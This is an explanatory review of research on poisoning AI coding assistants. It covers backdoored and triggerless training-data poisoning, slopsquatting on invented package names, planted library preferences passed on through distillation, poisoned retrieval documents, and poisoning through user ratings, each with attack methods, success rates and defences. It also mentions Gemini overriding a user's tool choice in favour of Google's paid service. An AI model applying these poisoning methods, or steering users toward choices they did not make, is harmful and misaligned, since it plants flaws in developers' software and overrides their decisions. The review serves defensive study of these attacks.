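Schuster and colleagues poisoned the training data of two code completion models. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, used an older type of network that Microsoft had deployed in its programming tools.

The first version of the attack targeted everyone. The researchers planted three unsafe choices: ECB mode, the SSLv3 protocol, and too few iterations when turning a password into an encryption key. Each iteration makes guessing the password slower. For each choice, they inserted an unsafe line into 800 ordinary code files. They also added files that used the encryption and connection libraries in other ways, so that the model would stay accurate on those uses. They combined the poison for all three choices in one training set and trained each model on it from scratch.

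The table gives the results for the GPT-2 model on 1,500 test files. Some editors show a ranked list of suggestions, so it matters how often the unsafe choice comes first as well as how probable it is.

| Unsafe choice | Ranked first, clean model | Ranked first, poisoned model | Average probability, clean model | Average probability, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 88.2% |
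| SSLv3 protocol | 2.2% | 90.5% | 21.4% | 60.9% |
| Too few iterations | 0.6% | 77.4% | 8.0% | 24.5% |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the measure. An editor that lists the most probable completion first would put the unsafe number at the top in about three out of four files, while an assistant that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would write it in only about one out of four.

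The attack worked less well on Pythia than on GPT-2. SSLv3 rose from 0% to 39.5% of top suggestions, but ECB was never the top suggestion. Neither model became less accurate overall. The correct completion was among the GPT-2 model's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before poisoning and 92.6% to 92.9% afterwards.

The success rates may have been so high partly because the training set had few clean examples of choosing an encryption mode. Schuster and colleagues estimate that only 2% of the projects in it, about 56, choose an AES mode. The 800 planted lines may well have outnumbered the clean ones. A modern pretraining set contains far more code that selects an encryption mode, so 800 poisoned files would probably not be enough.

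The second version targeted one project. The researchers looked for text that appears in most of the project's files and almost nowhere else, such as the name of one of its modules. Their poisoned files paired this text with the unsafe choice, while other files without the text showed the safe choice. A developer would want the same completion with or without the module name, so the name is a trigger and this version is a backdoor. Nobody has to insert the trigger, because the victim's code already contains it.

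Targeting specific projects through training data alone worked only partly, even with 3,000 unsafe and 3,000 safe files, because much of the effect carried over to the model's default suggestions for other files. In the GPT-2 model, the share of tests in which ECB was the top suggestion rose from 0% to 49.5% on the targeted projects' files and from 0% to 22.0% on other files. The results for SSLv3 were similar, at 46.3% and 25.0%.

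An attacker who controlled the training itself could confine the behaviour much better. ECB then came first in 73.6% of tests on targeted files and 0.3% of tests on others, and its average probability in the other files fell from 7.7% to 0.3%. A tester without the victim's files would have found the poisoned model safer than the clean one. Tran and colleagues criticise the version aimed at everyone because it lacks this stealth.

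### Poisoned code generators

Cotroneo and colleagues studied models that turn an English description into a few lines of Python, rather than completion models, which continue existing code. They started with 823 descriptions and their code, including 255 descriptions that had both a safe and a vulnerable version. The unpoisoned models learned only from safe code. To poison an example, the researchers swapped in the vulnerable version and left the description unchanged. This is the identity trigger in Fendley and colleagues' scheme.

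The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and trained an older design, Seq2Seq, from scratch. Each poisoned training set had 20 poisoned examples (2.9% of the total), all with flaws from one of three groups: unsafe handling of outside input (such as SQL injection), insecure configuration (such as missing certificate checks) and weak data protection (such as poor encryption). Team members then read the models' answers to 100 test descriptions, split about evenly among the three groups.

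| Model | No poison | Unsafe input handling | Insecure configuration | Weak data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0% | 11.8% | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 0% | 41.2% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 0% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

Each percentage is based on only 33 or 34 answers, and the highest, 41.2%, represents 14 vulnerable answers, so small differences between the groups mean little. With 40 poisoned examples, or 5.8% of the training set, the success rate was as high as 81%. Averaged over all poison rates, the attack succeeded least often with input-handling flaws (18.9%) and most often with data-protection flaws (28.5%). Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that this is because code with an input-handling flaw is longer, while a data-protection flaw may need only one changed name or number. They nevertheless conclude that the type of flaw did not affect the attack's success.

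The 0% baseline is unusually low because the clean training set contained no vulnerable code. A general-purpose assistant, which is trained on public code, would have a higher baseline.

The 2.9% poison rate also understates the attacker's share of the relevant training data. The dataset had only 73 pairs of vulnerable and safe code on configuration, and 73 on data protection. If the 33 test descriptions for each group came from these pairs, at most 40 pairs were left for training, which matches the largest number of poisoned examples in the study. Twenty poisoned examples would then be at least half of the training examples for that group of flaws, and 40 would be all of them. The experiment shows what happens when an attacker controls most of the relevant examples in a small fine-tuning set, but it is not evidence that poisoning 3% of a large and varied set would be enough.

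Poisoned fine-tuning data is a realistic threat. Cotroneo and colleagues note that people often fine-tune on about a thousand examples downloaded from public sites, without checking them for security. They also describe how a poisoned model might choose an unsafe library, such as by writing code that loads stored data with Python's `pickle`, which can run code hidden in the data.

The study measured correctness by how closely a model's answers matched the reference code, and poisoning barely changed this for the two pretrained models. But text similarity will almost certainly miss a flaw that consists of one or two changed tokens.

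### An attack for under 100 dollars

An attacker who can fine-tune a model directly doesn't need to get poisoned data into a developer's dataset. Direct fine-tuning is easy with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters, change them and share the result. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear made such a model write vulnerable code. Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that the experiment took about an hour and cost under $100.

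*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes how Paxton-Fear trained a model to write insecure code. She first found that extra training could change the model's coding style, and that the model kept the new style even when told directly to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to teach it a security flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. The model regularly produced code with this flaw, including for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas.

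SecurityLab calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger, and its description fits triggerless poisoning. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* mentions hidden behaviours that activate only under specific conditions, though this may describe such attacks in general rather than this experiment. The experiment was probably triggerless, but neither account confirms this.

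The strength of the effect is also unclear. SecurityLab's account does not name the model or give a success rate or a baseline, so "regularly" could mean 30% of answers or 95%. If the ten examples were the only fine-tuning data, the poison rate at that stage was 100%, with no clean examples to counteract them. Ten examples hidden among a thousand clean ones would be a much harder test. The experiment does show that someone who controls the training can change a model's coding habits with little effort.

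Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also found larger models more susceptible, in tests of 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The attacker still has to persuade people to use the altered model. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin's reply to an earlier Semgrep essay, argues that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Users who accept only the original release and check its hash are unaffected. Checking the hash is a good defence against tampering with a finished model, but it doesn't protect against poison in the original developer's training data, because the official release would then carry the flaw and have the right hash.

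In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Semgrep acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, but argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Semgrep sells security tools and has a commercial interest in the warning, but an unsafe default in a popular model could be mistaken for an ordinary bad habit.

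The risk is greater when the model can run its own code. Coding agents often do this before anyone has read the code, so a programmer has no chance to notice the flaw first. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead these agents to run an attacker's code.

A model can learn to write insecure code through fine-tuning or from user ratings that reward it. The damage may extend beyond programming, because training on insecure code can make some models behave badly in unrelated conversations.

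### Checking the code with static analysis

Static analysis tools such as CodeQL and Bandit check a program for known dangerous patterns without running it. A rule that flags `verify=False` does so whether a programmer, a clean model or a poisoned model wrote the line. Like the medical fact check that Alber and colleagues proposed, the rule needs neither the training data nor a clean model. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* recommends pairing Copilot with such security tools, both when training the model and when generating code.

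These tools work best on flaws with a recognisable form, including all three unsafe lines in the table of examples. They work less well on incomplete code. Cotroneo and colleagues had to read their models' answers by hand because, they explain, the available tools work only on complete code that compiles. A completion model's suggestions are often fragments too, so a tool may be able to check them only once the surrounding file is finished.

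Results also depend on the static analysis tool. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to identify vulnerable scripts in their training data, yet they report that their attack withstood a different defence based on static analysis. They also mention an earlier attack that used language models to make vulnerable code harder for such tools to recognise. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence against a deliberate attack than against an accident, because only an attacker has a reason to evade the tool's detection rules.

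Some flaws have no dangerous pattern. Suppose a web shop lets any logged-in customer open any invoice by changing the number in the address. Each line of code may be harmless by itself, but nothing checks that the invoice belongs to the customer, and a general-purpose scanning tool has no information about who is supposed to see which invoice. Tools can also raise false alarms, for instance when a programmer turns off the certificate check on purpose to reach a test machine. Programmers who see many false alarms may start ignoring the warnings.

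Even a good tool reduces the harm from a shifted default without removing it. In the invented example of certificate checks, a tool that caught 90% of the cases would cut the clean model's rate from 3 unsafe scripts per 100 to 0.3, and the poisoned model's from 30 to 3. The poisoned model's rate would still be ten times the clean model's, and the same as the clean model's rate without the tool.

A company that keeps its scan results can also use them to spot a shift in a model's coding habits. If warnings about certificate checks become ten times as frequent in the week after a model update, the new model is a likely cause.

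### Asking for secure code

A programmer can sometimes avoid an unsafe default by explicitly asking for the safe form, such as a database query that keeps the user's input separate from the command. But this works only for people who know about the flaw, and they are also the most likely to notice it in the answer.

A general request for secure code is easier for the user to write, but it leaves the model to work out what could go wrong. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* tested something similar by asking Copilot Chat, the conversational version of the assistant, to fix flawed snippets, which it did "to a certain extent". The test involved repairing existing code, with a model that nobody had deliberately poisoned.

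A poisoned model may respond less well to requests for secure code. In Paxton-Fear's first test, the model ignored a direct instruction to return to its old coding style. If planted flaws persist in the same way, asking for secure code will not reliably bring back the safe form. But security may differ from style, because a model has probably seen many explanations of why ECB is unsafe. A few poisoned examples may leave that knowledge intact, and the model could then use it when a request mentions security.

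To test whether asking for secure code counteracts the poisoning, researchers could give a clean and a poisoned model the same programming tasks, with and without that request, and compare how often the code is vulnerable in each of the four cases. If the request lowered the poisoned model's rate to that of the clean one, a standing instruction to write secure code would be an easy temporary remedy. It would not help with completion models like the ones Schuster and colleagues attacked, which continue code and were not built to follow instructions, so their users can only reject insecure suggestions.

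## Tampered library recommendations

A program's security also depends on the packages it uses. Packages, or libraries, are bundles of code that other people publish for jobs such as reading web pages or drawing charts. If a programmer asks a language model to write a program without naming the packages, the program will use whichever ones the model chooses by default.

### How one line brings in a stranger's code

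A package registry is a public collection of packages that programmers download by name. PyPI, the main registry for Python, has about 857,000 names, and npm, the main one for JavaScript, has about 4.2 million. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload (Churilov, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

Suppose a model writes a Python script with the line `import requests`, which loads a popular package for fetching web pages. If the computer doesn't have the package, the programmer types `pip install requests`, and the installer downloads whatever PyPI holds under that name, along with its dependencies. The import line then runs the package's code every time the script starts, with the same access to files, passwords and the network as the script. Coding agents often carry out these steps on their own. They also add the name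 to the project's manifest, a file that lists its packages, so every colleague or server that installs the project downloads the package too.

A tampered library recommendation gives an attacker more than a single unsafe line of code does. If a script skips the certificate check, an attacker has to intercept its connection to the server, and gains only what passes over that connection. The owner of a malicious package can run any code on every machine that installs it, without having to look for victims. The owner can also keep the package harmless until many projects use it, then add the malicious code in an update. A tool that scans only the project's own files will find only an ordinary import.

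### Preferences nobody planned

Models favour particular packages without any poisoning. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks that named no library. The models often used NumPy, a package for numerical work, including in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The prompt's instruction to use an external library may have inflated that figure, but looser wording produced similar preferences. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, close to the 34 in the reference solutions, although the paper treats this as a lack of diversity.

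The preferences are clearer in new projects, where several libraries would work. When asked for the initial code of a database project, all eight models used the SQLAlchemy library in at least 99% of their answers. Twist and colleagues also asked the models to rank the best libraries for each project, but the rankings poorly predicted which libraries the models used in code, so a tester has to count imports to measure a library default.

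Models also favour certain companies' online services. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 30 kinds of program and scored how unequally each model used the available providers, from 0 for equal use to nearly 1 for using only one. The median score was 0.80. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. In one case, a model went beyond a default and overrode the user's choice. A researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program built on the open-source tool Dragonfly, and the model rewrote it to use Google's paid service.

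Newer models have strong preferences too. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from the benchmarking firm Amplifying, reports how Claude Fable 5 responded to requests such as "add caching" in four starter projects. The model picked GitHub Actions in all 55 answers about automated testing and release, and the payment company Stripe in all 21 about payments. In 21% of its picks, it wrote the feature itself, which leaves fewer chances to recommend a bad package. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 11%. Amplifying sells such measurements to tool vendors, so it has an interest in showing that these defaults matter.

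A model has fewer chances to apply its default choice of library in most work on existing software. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to real projects. Only 1.3% added a new package, and the agents used a more varied set of libraries than earlier tests had suggested. A planted library preference would probably do the most damage at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen its packages.

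### Old and abandoned packages

Even the right package can be unsafe if the version is old. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to solve 1,000 programming problems and note a version beside each import. Between 37% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model, included a version with a publicly known vulnerability. The researchers chose problems whose libraries all had known vulnerabilities, so ordinary programs should show lower rates.

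The models tended to choose the same versions. Across all ten models, 75% of the version labels for `requests` were for one release, 2.31.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that older releases dominate because references to them have had longer to accumulate in documentation and public code. The typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the newest text in the model's training data, so newer training data doesn't by itself fix the problem.

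Agents are less likely to declare an outdated version if they look up the latest one. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both models did so in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs, because GitHub Actions has no command for fetching the latest release and the agents typed a version from memory. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither model declared an outdated version for Python and JavaScript packages, where the agents mostly used installation commands that fetch the newest version.

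An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) found known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of the packages that agents added or updated in real projects, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable packages. The agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of task, so the gap does not show that agents choose worse.

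Models also recommend packages that their maintainers have abandoned. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes generated code that refers to deprecated packages, or to old web locations that an attacker could take over.

### Invented names

Some packages that language models recommend don't exist. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 different invented package names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. An attacker can register such a name, upload malware under it, and wait for a model to suggest it to someone, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

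Churilov gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models in April 2026, collecting 199,840 answers, and checked the package names in them against the live registries in November.

| Models | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2024 average | 5.2% |
| Open models, 2024 average | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025, open) | 4.8% |
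| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 5.0% |

The best commercial models have barely improved on GPT-4 Turbo, which invented packages at a rate of 3.59% in the earlier study. The one open model Churilov tested has caught up with them, but smaller open models may not have. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that coding models people run on their own computers invented packages at rates of up to 10% on routine requests and 40% to 73% on requests designed to provoke the error. Churilov's models answered from memory, but an agent that tries to install an invented package will usually get an error unless someone has registered the name.

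Of 2,282 package names that the five models invented, someone registered only 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had previously removed because they contained malware.

Slopsquatting needs no access to training data, but the attacker has to use names that models already invent, and each one is rare. All five models invented the same 104 names, which appeared 2,699 times in total. On average, each name appeared about 26 times, or once in every 7,700 answers, though the rate would be higher for requests related to the package. Someone who can poison the training data can choose the name and make it far more common.

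### From teacher to student

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted preferences in a teacher model and measured the effect on a student model trained on its answers. They assumed that the attacker could get some of the contractors who write fine-tuning examples to add poisoned ones, but could not control the training or the distillation.

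The researchers tested six planted behaviours. One inserted an advertisement for a fictitious retailer into answers, and another inserted a phishing link. A third set children's poems in the United States, and a fourth added meat dishes to recipe summaries. The last two affected code. One made generated passwords easy to guess, and the other imported an unverified package in place of Beautiful Soup, a well-known library for reading web pages.

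For the main advertising test, they fine-tuned Gemma2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples and distilled it into the smaller Gemma2-2B. They used 25 poisoned examples (0.25%) to make the advertisement appear only in summaries of product reviews, and 50 (0.5%) to make it appear across many tasks. The library test used Gemma2-9B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B, from another model family, as the student. Clean models never showed the advertisement or imported the unverified package, so the baseline rate is 0% throughout the table.

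| Planted behaviour | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement confined to one task | The chosen task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Advertisement confined to one task | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Advertisement across tasks | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Advertisement across tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Unverified library | Code requests | 58.0% | 77.0% |

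When the advertisement was confined to one task, the student's rate was only 7.5 percentage points above the teacher's. The results varied by 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student over three training runs, so this pair alone is weak evidence that distillation amplifies the behaviour. But the student also had the higher rate in the three other pairs of models Chaudhari and colleagues tried, and for each of the other planted behaviours, so it seems likely that distillation causes a small increase.

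The increase on unfamiliar tasks is much larger. The teacher mostly inserted the advertisement in the kinds of task that the poison had covered, while the student put it into a third of its answers on tasks that neither model had trained on. With other pairs of models, the student's rate on such tasks was up to 29 times the teacher's, though that multiple is large partly because the teacher's rate was only 1.6%.

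The number of poisoned examples used to train each model may explain this. The teacher's 10,000 training examples included 50 poisoned ones. If it then put the advertisement into 69% of the 5,000 answers used for distillation, the student was trained on about 3,460 answers with the advertisement, across ten tasks. Training on that mixture could teach the student to include the advertisement in any answer. In the confined version, the same calculation gives about 350 advertisements, all in product-review summaries, and the behavior stayed confined to that task.

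The poison counts are low partly because of the experiment's setup. Chaudhari and colleagues trained the teacher on clean data from one set of tasks, used a different set for distillation, and took the poisoned examples from the distillation tasks. The 25 poisoned examples were therefore probably the teacher's only fine-tuning examples of the chosen task, with no clean ones to counteract them. A developer whose data already included thousands of ordinary review summaries might see a weaker effect.

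A company's model can learn to import the planted package even if the company never handles the poisoned data. Its training set would contain only the teacher's answers. Inspecting those answers should be easier than finding the original 25 poisoned examples, because the wrong package would appear in many of the answers.

### Poison outside the target topic

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Thought-Transfer* that a developer could check every training example about web scraping (collecting data from websites) and still miss poison that causes bad imports in web-scraping programs. They took 20,000 programming examples that included written-out reasoning and altered the reasoning in 200 of them (1%). None of the 200 was a web-scraping task, and each kept its original question and correct final answer. After training on this set, Qwen2.5-14B imported an unverified package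 in 98 of 100 web-scraping tests.

The paper gives no baseline for the code test, but in its other tests the unpoisoned model never showed the planted behaviour. In one of those tests, the researchers altered 10 of 1,000 examples, all on chemistry, and the model then recommended a particular privacy service in 69% of answers about online privacy.

Filtering by topic fails here because an example's label describes only its question, while the model learns from the whole example. Removing every web-scraping example would remove none of the poison, and could strengthen the attack by taking out clean examples that use the right library. *Thought-Transfer* assumes that the training data contains no examples of the target task, which may be one reason for the 98%.

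A search for suspicious package names doesn't depend on the topic. In 2025, Chaudhari and colleagues recommended that developers check code examples against a list of approved libraries. Such a check could find a wrong package named in the altered reasoning, provided it covers the reasoning as well as the final code. It would not detect a planted preference for an approved library.

### Poisoned documents at run time

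An attacker can get a similar result without touching the training data. Some coding assistants search a collection of documentation before they answer. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) added poisoned documents to such a collection, and unpoisoned models then recommended the attacker's package in more than half of tests for popular libraries such as the charting package Matplotlib. Some attacks still worked when only 0.01% of the documents were poisoned.

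### What package controls can stop

Controls on packages check what is about to enter a project, whatever led the model to pick it.

An approved-package list is the most direct protection against an unknown package. The company decides which packages its programmers and agents may install, and its tools reject everything else, however plausible the name. Someone has to examine each new package, which takes time, and a list that doesn't specify versions can still allow an unsafe version of an approved package.

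A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. This keeps a malicious update out of a project until someone updates the lock file. It offers little protection when a model adds a new package, because the installer records that package too. Wang and colleagues tested a related measure and found that giving models fixed versions from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable versions, but telling them to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference.

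Sharma and colleagues built a registry check that blocks an agent from adding a missing or outdated package and reports the problem so that the agent can correct it. With it, Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs in which it had first chosen an outdated version, and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. But the check accepts any package that is real and current, including malware that someone has just registered under an invented name. Requiring the newest release also conflicts with the practice of waiting a few days before updating, which gives others time to discover a malicious release.

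To catch registered malware, Raj and Sahu added a classifier that uses a package's name and registry record. Code produced with their system was free of invented packages in 76% of runs, so the system is not enough by itself.

Registries can also reserve names so that attackers can't register them. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm replaces malware it removes with placeholders. After Churilov reported the names that all five models had invented, PyPI's security team found that 41 of them were still open to registration under its rules. Registries can reserve the names that models invent most often, but an attacker who poisons a model can pick a name that no clean model has ever suggested.

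None of these controls would stop a shift towards a real but weaker package. Suppose a company has approved two libraries for reading uploaded files, and the maintainers of one are slow to fix security flaws. A clean model might choose the weaker one in 10% of new projects and a poisoned model in 60% (these figures are invented). Both libraries exist and are current, and the lock file would record either one. The company could remove the weaker library from its approved list, but only if someone there knows that it is weaker.

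Poisoning that shifts a model's library recommendations may show only in how often the model chooses each library, and those rates also differ between clean models. *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends at the same date. Asked which service to use for switching software features on and off, Fable chose PostHog all nine times and Opus chose it five times out of nine. A vendor that paid someone to poison the training data could produce much the same result.

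## Defaults changed through user ratings

Many chatbots let people rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some companies train later versions on those ratings. Someone who wants a model to favour a software library or repeat a false claim may therefore not need to plant text in its training data. They can give a thumbs-up when the model writes such an answer, which can make that answer more likely for other users.

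### How a rating changes a model

Preference data can be paired, where a person picks the better of two answers to the same request, or single-answer, where a person marks one answer as good or bad. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that most of the ratings users give companies for free are single-answer.

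Preference tuning on either kind can work with the same quantity, which compares the model being trained with a frozen copy from before the training:

r(x, y) = log( p′(y | x) / p(y | x) )

Here p is the old model's probability of giving answer y to request x, and p′ is the new model's. If training leaves the probability unchanged, r is zero. If training doubles it, r is about 0.69, whether the old probability was one in ten or one in a million.

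Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for paired data, raises r for the chosen answer relative to r for the rejected one. DPO depends only on the gap between the two, so both answers can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers, raising r for those with a thumbs-up and lowering it for those with a thumbs-down, relative to how far the model as a whole has moved from the old copy.

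Many companies instead train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like an answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. Ratings can therefore affect its answers even to requests that raters never saw.

With any of these methods, users can only rate what the model has written, so an attacker who wants to reinforce an answer must first get the model to produce it.

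### An attack through prompts and ratings

Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that user ratings can change a model's defaults. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate answers but cannot edit the training data. The attacker writes prompts that make the model sometimes give an ordinary answer and sometimes the one the attacker wants to plant, then rates the planted answer more highly. After the developer trains on these ratings, the model favours the planted answer even when a prompt contains none of the attacker's wording, so the attack is triggerless even though the training data contains the attacker's prompts.

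In the main test, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and represented honest users' ratings. The planted claims described two invented jungle animals. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted a success whenever the model gave the planted statement a higher probability than the ordinary one. A later version of the paper adds a check on Qwen 2.5-7B.

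They first measured an upper bound by writing the poisoned answers directly into the data, which a real user cannot do. Success rose from a baseline of 5% to 97% on multiple-choice questions, and reached 93% on open questions. This is good evidence that preference tuning can change a model's knowledge, and not only its tone and style, as many researchers had believed. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

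The next table shows what the attacker achieved through ratings alone, on multiple-choice questions.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Baseline rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 of 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 of 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Code that skips the certificate check | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0% to 3% | 53% |

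The first row covers two versions of the attack. The news rows show averages over 240 training runs on four false headlines about Apple, the US stock market, interest rates and unemployment. General-knowledge scores stayed at about 60%.

Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned ratings are enough to make a model write unsafe code, but the 53% result in the table used 2,000 poisoned ratings, or 40% of the training data. The code test covered only one flaw, a skipped certificate check in programs that contact a cryptocurrency exchange. It doesn't show that the model would skip the check in other programs.

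The researchers also conclude that honest ratings do little to counteract poisoning, because the attack's success rate was still 73% with 10,000 clean examples. But those examples had nothing to do with the false headlines, and Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little to learn from them. On a real service, other people would ask about interest rates too, and some would reward accurate answers.

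### Preferring an answer and writing it

These multiple-choice scores are as coarse as the ones in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining study. A model that scores 51% might still rarely describe the invented animal unprompted.

On open questions about the invented animals, the attack through ratings alone succeeded only 16% of the time, even with 5,000 of the 10,000 examples poisoned. That figure may be too high. The researchers told GPT-4o, which judged the answers, to count any claim that treated a fictional animal as real, and an unpoisoned model may sometimes make such claims.

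The attack worked much better for insecure code, reaching 60% on open requests. The model had probably already seen many programs that skip the certificate check, so the ratings only had to make it write such code more often. The open-question and multiple-choice scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a lower learning rate and three passes over the data for the open tests to keep the model from collapsing.

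Hilel and colleagues also tried the attack with DPO, and its success rate was no higher than 11%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness even when the attacker writes both answers in each pair. In 10% of the pairs, the attacker planted an unrequested negative view of AI in the chosen answer. The paper calls the topic of AI a trigger, but an attack tied to a topic is still triggerless. After DPO, the models preferred the planted answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they expressed the negative view much less often when answering new questions. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains the relative probability of the two answers, not the probability of the planted answer itself.

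### Attackers who control the preference data

The best-known tests of poisoned preference data mostly concern backdoors. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two attacks on 21 open models, using DPO. The first altered 3% of a preference dataset so that models would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The second altered 5% of a different dataset to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. Both added a short, harmless-looking sentence to the user's request as a trigger.

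With the trigger present, the rate of mentions of the planted name or topic was 0.7 to 82 percentage points higher than in a clean model, depending on the model attacked. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable. Vulnerability increased with size among the Qwen-2.5 models but was lower in the larger of two Yi-1.5 models.

Fu and colleagues report that the models generally stayed within 2% of clean ones when the trigger was absent, except for Llama-2-13B. Its mentions of Starbucks rose by 25 points with the trigger and differed from the clean model's by 16 points without it. For Tesla, the figures were 11 and 9 points. The attack was meant to install a backdoor, but it seems to have shifted this model's default as well.

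The researchers also warn that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but their own fitted curve for Llama-3-8B implies that a small amount does very little. At a poison rate of 1%, the model would mention Tesla in about 0.25% of answers when the trigger is present. That share would rise to about 4.5% at a rate of 3% and 79% at a rate of 5%, growing much faster than the amount of poison.

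In more recent work without a trigger, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) altered 5% of both the fine-tuning and the preference data for Llama-3.1-8B to teach it general traits, such as overconfidence, formality or a fondness for goblins. The model trained to be fond of goblins mentioned them in 50% of its answers on a set of standard tests. The researchers altered the fine-tuning data as well because, they argue, preference tuning can hardly teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows. The same limit may explain why ratings had so little effect on answers to open questions in Hilel and colleagues' experiment with invented animals.

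An attacker can also poison the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0.5% to 5% of preference pairs, selecting pairs related to safety. The reward model became much worse at judging safety, while its judgement of ordinary chat stayed close to normal at some poison rates. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it does not show how far a language model trained with that reward model would shift.

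### One user's share of the ratings

The hardest condition for a real attacker to meet is the 10% share. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand of them rated one answer a week (an invented figure), OpenAI would collect 500,000 ratings a week. An attacker would have to add about 55,000 a week to reach 10%.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that, for paired data, the number of added poisoned pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset. This suggests that the attack is far harder than it would be if a fixed number of poisoned ratings were enough. In Hilel and colleagues' news test, success fell only from 85% to 73% when the clean data grew fivefold. But they used KTO, the clean data was unrelated to the headlines, and the largest training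 set had 11,000 examples.

Companies also filter ratings before using them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team removed conversations that failed safety or privacy checks, discarded prompts that closely resembled others, and limited each character to 3% of the conversations.

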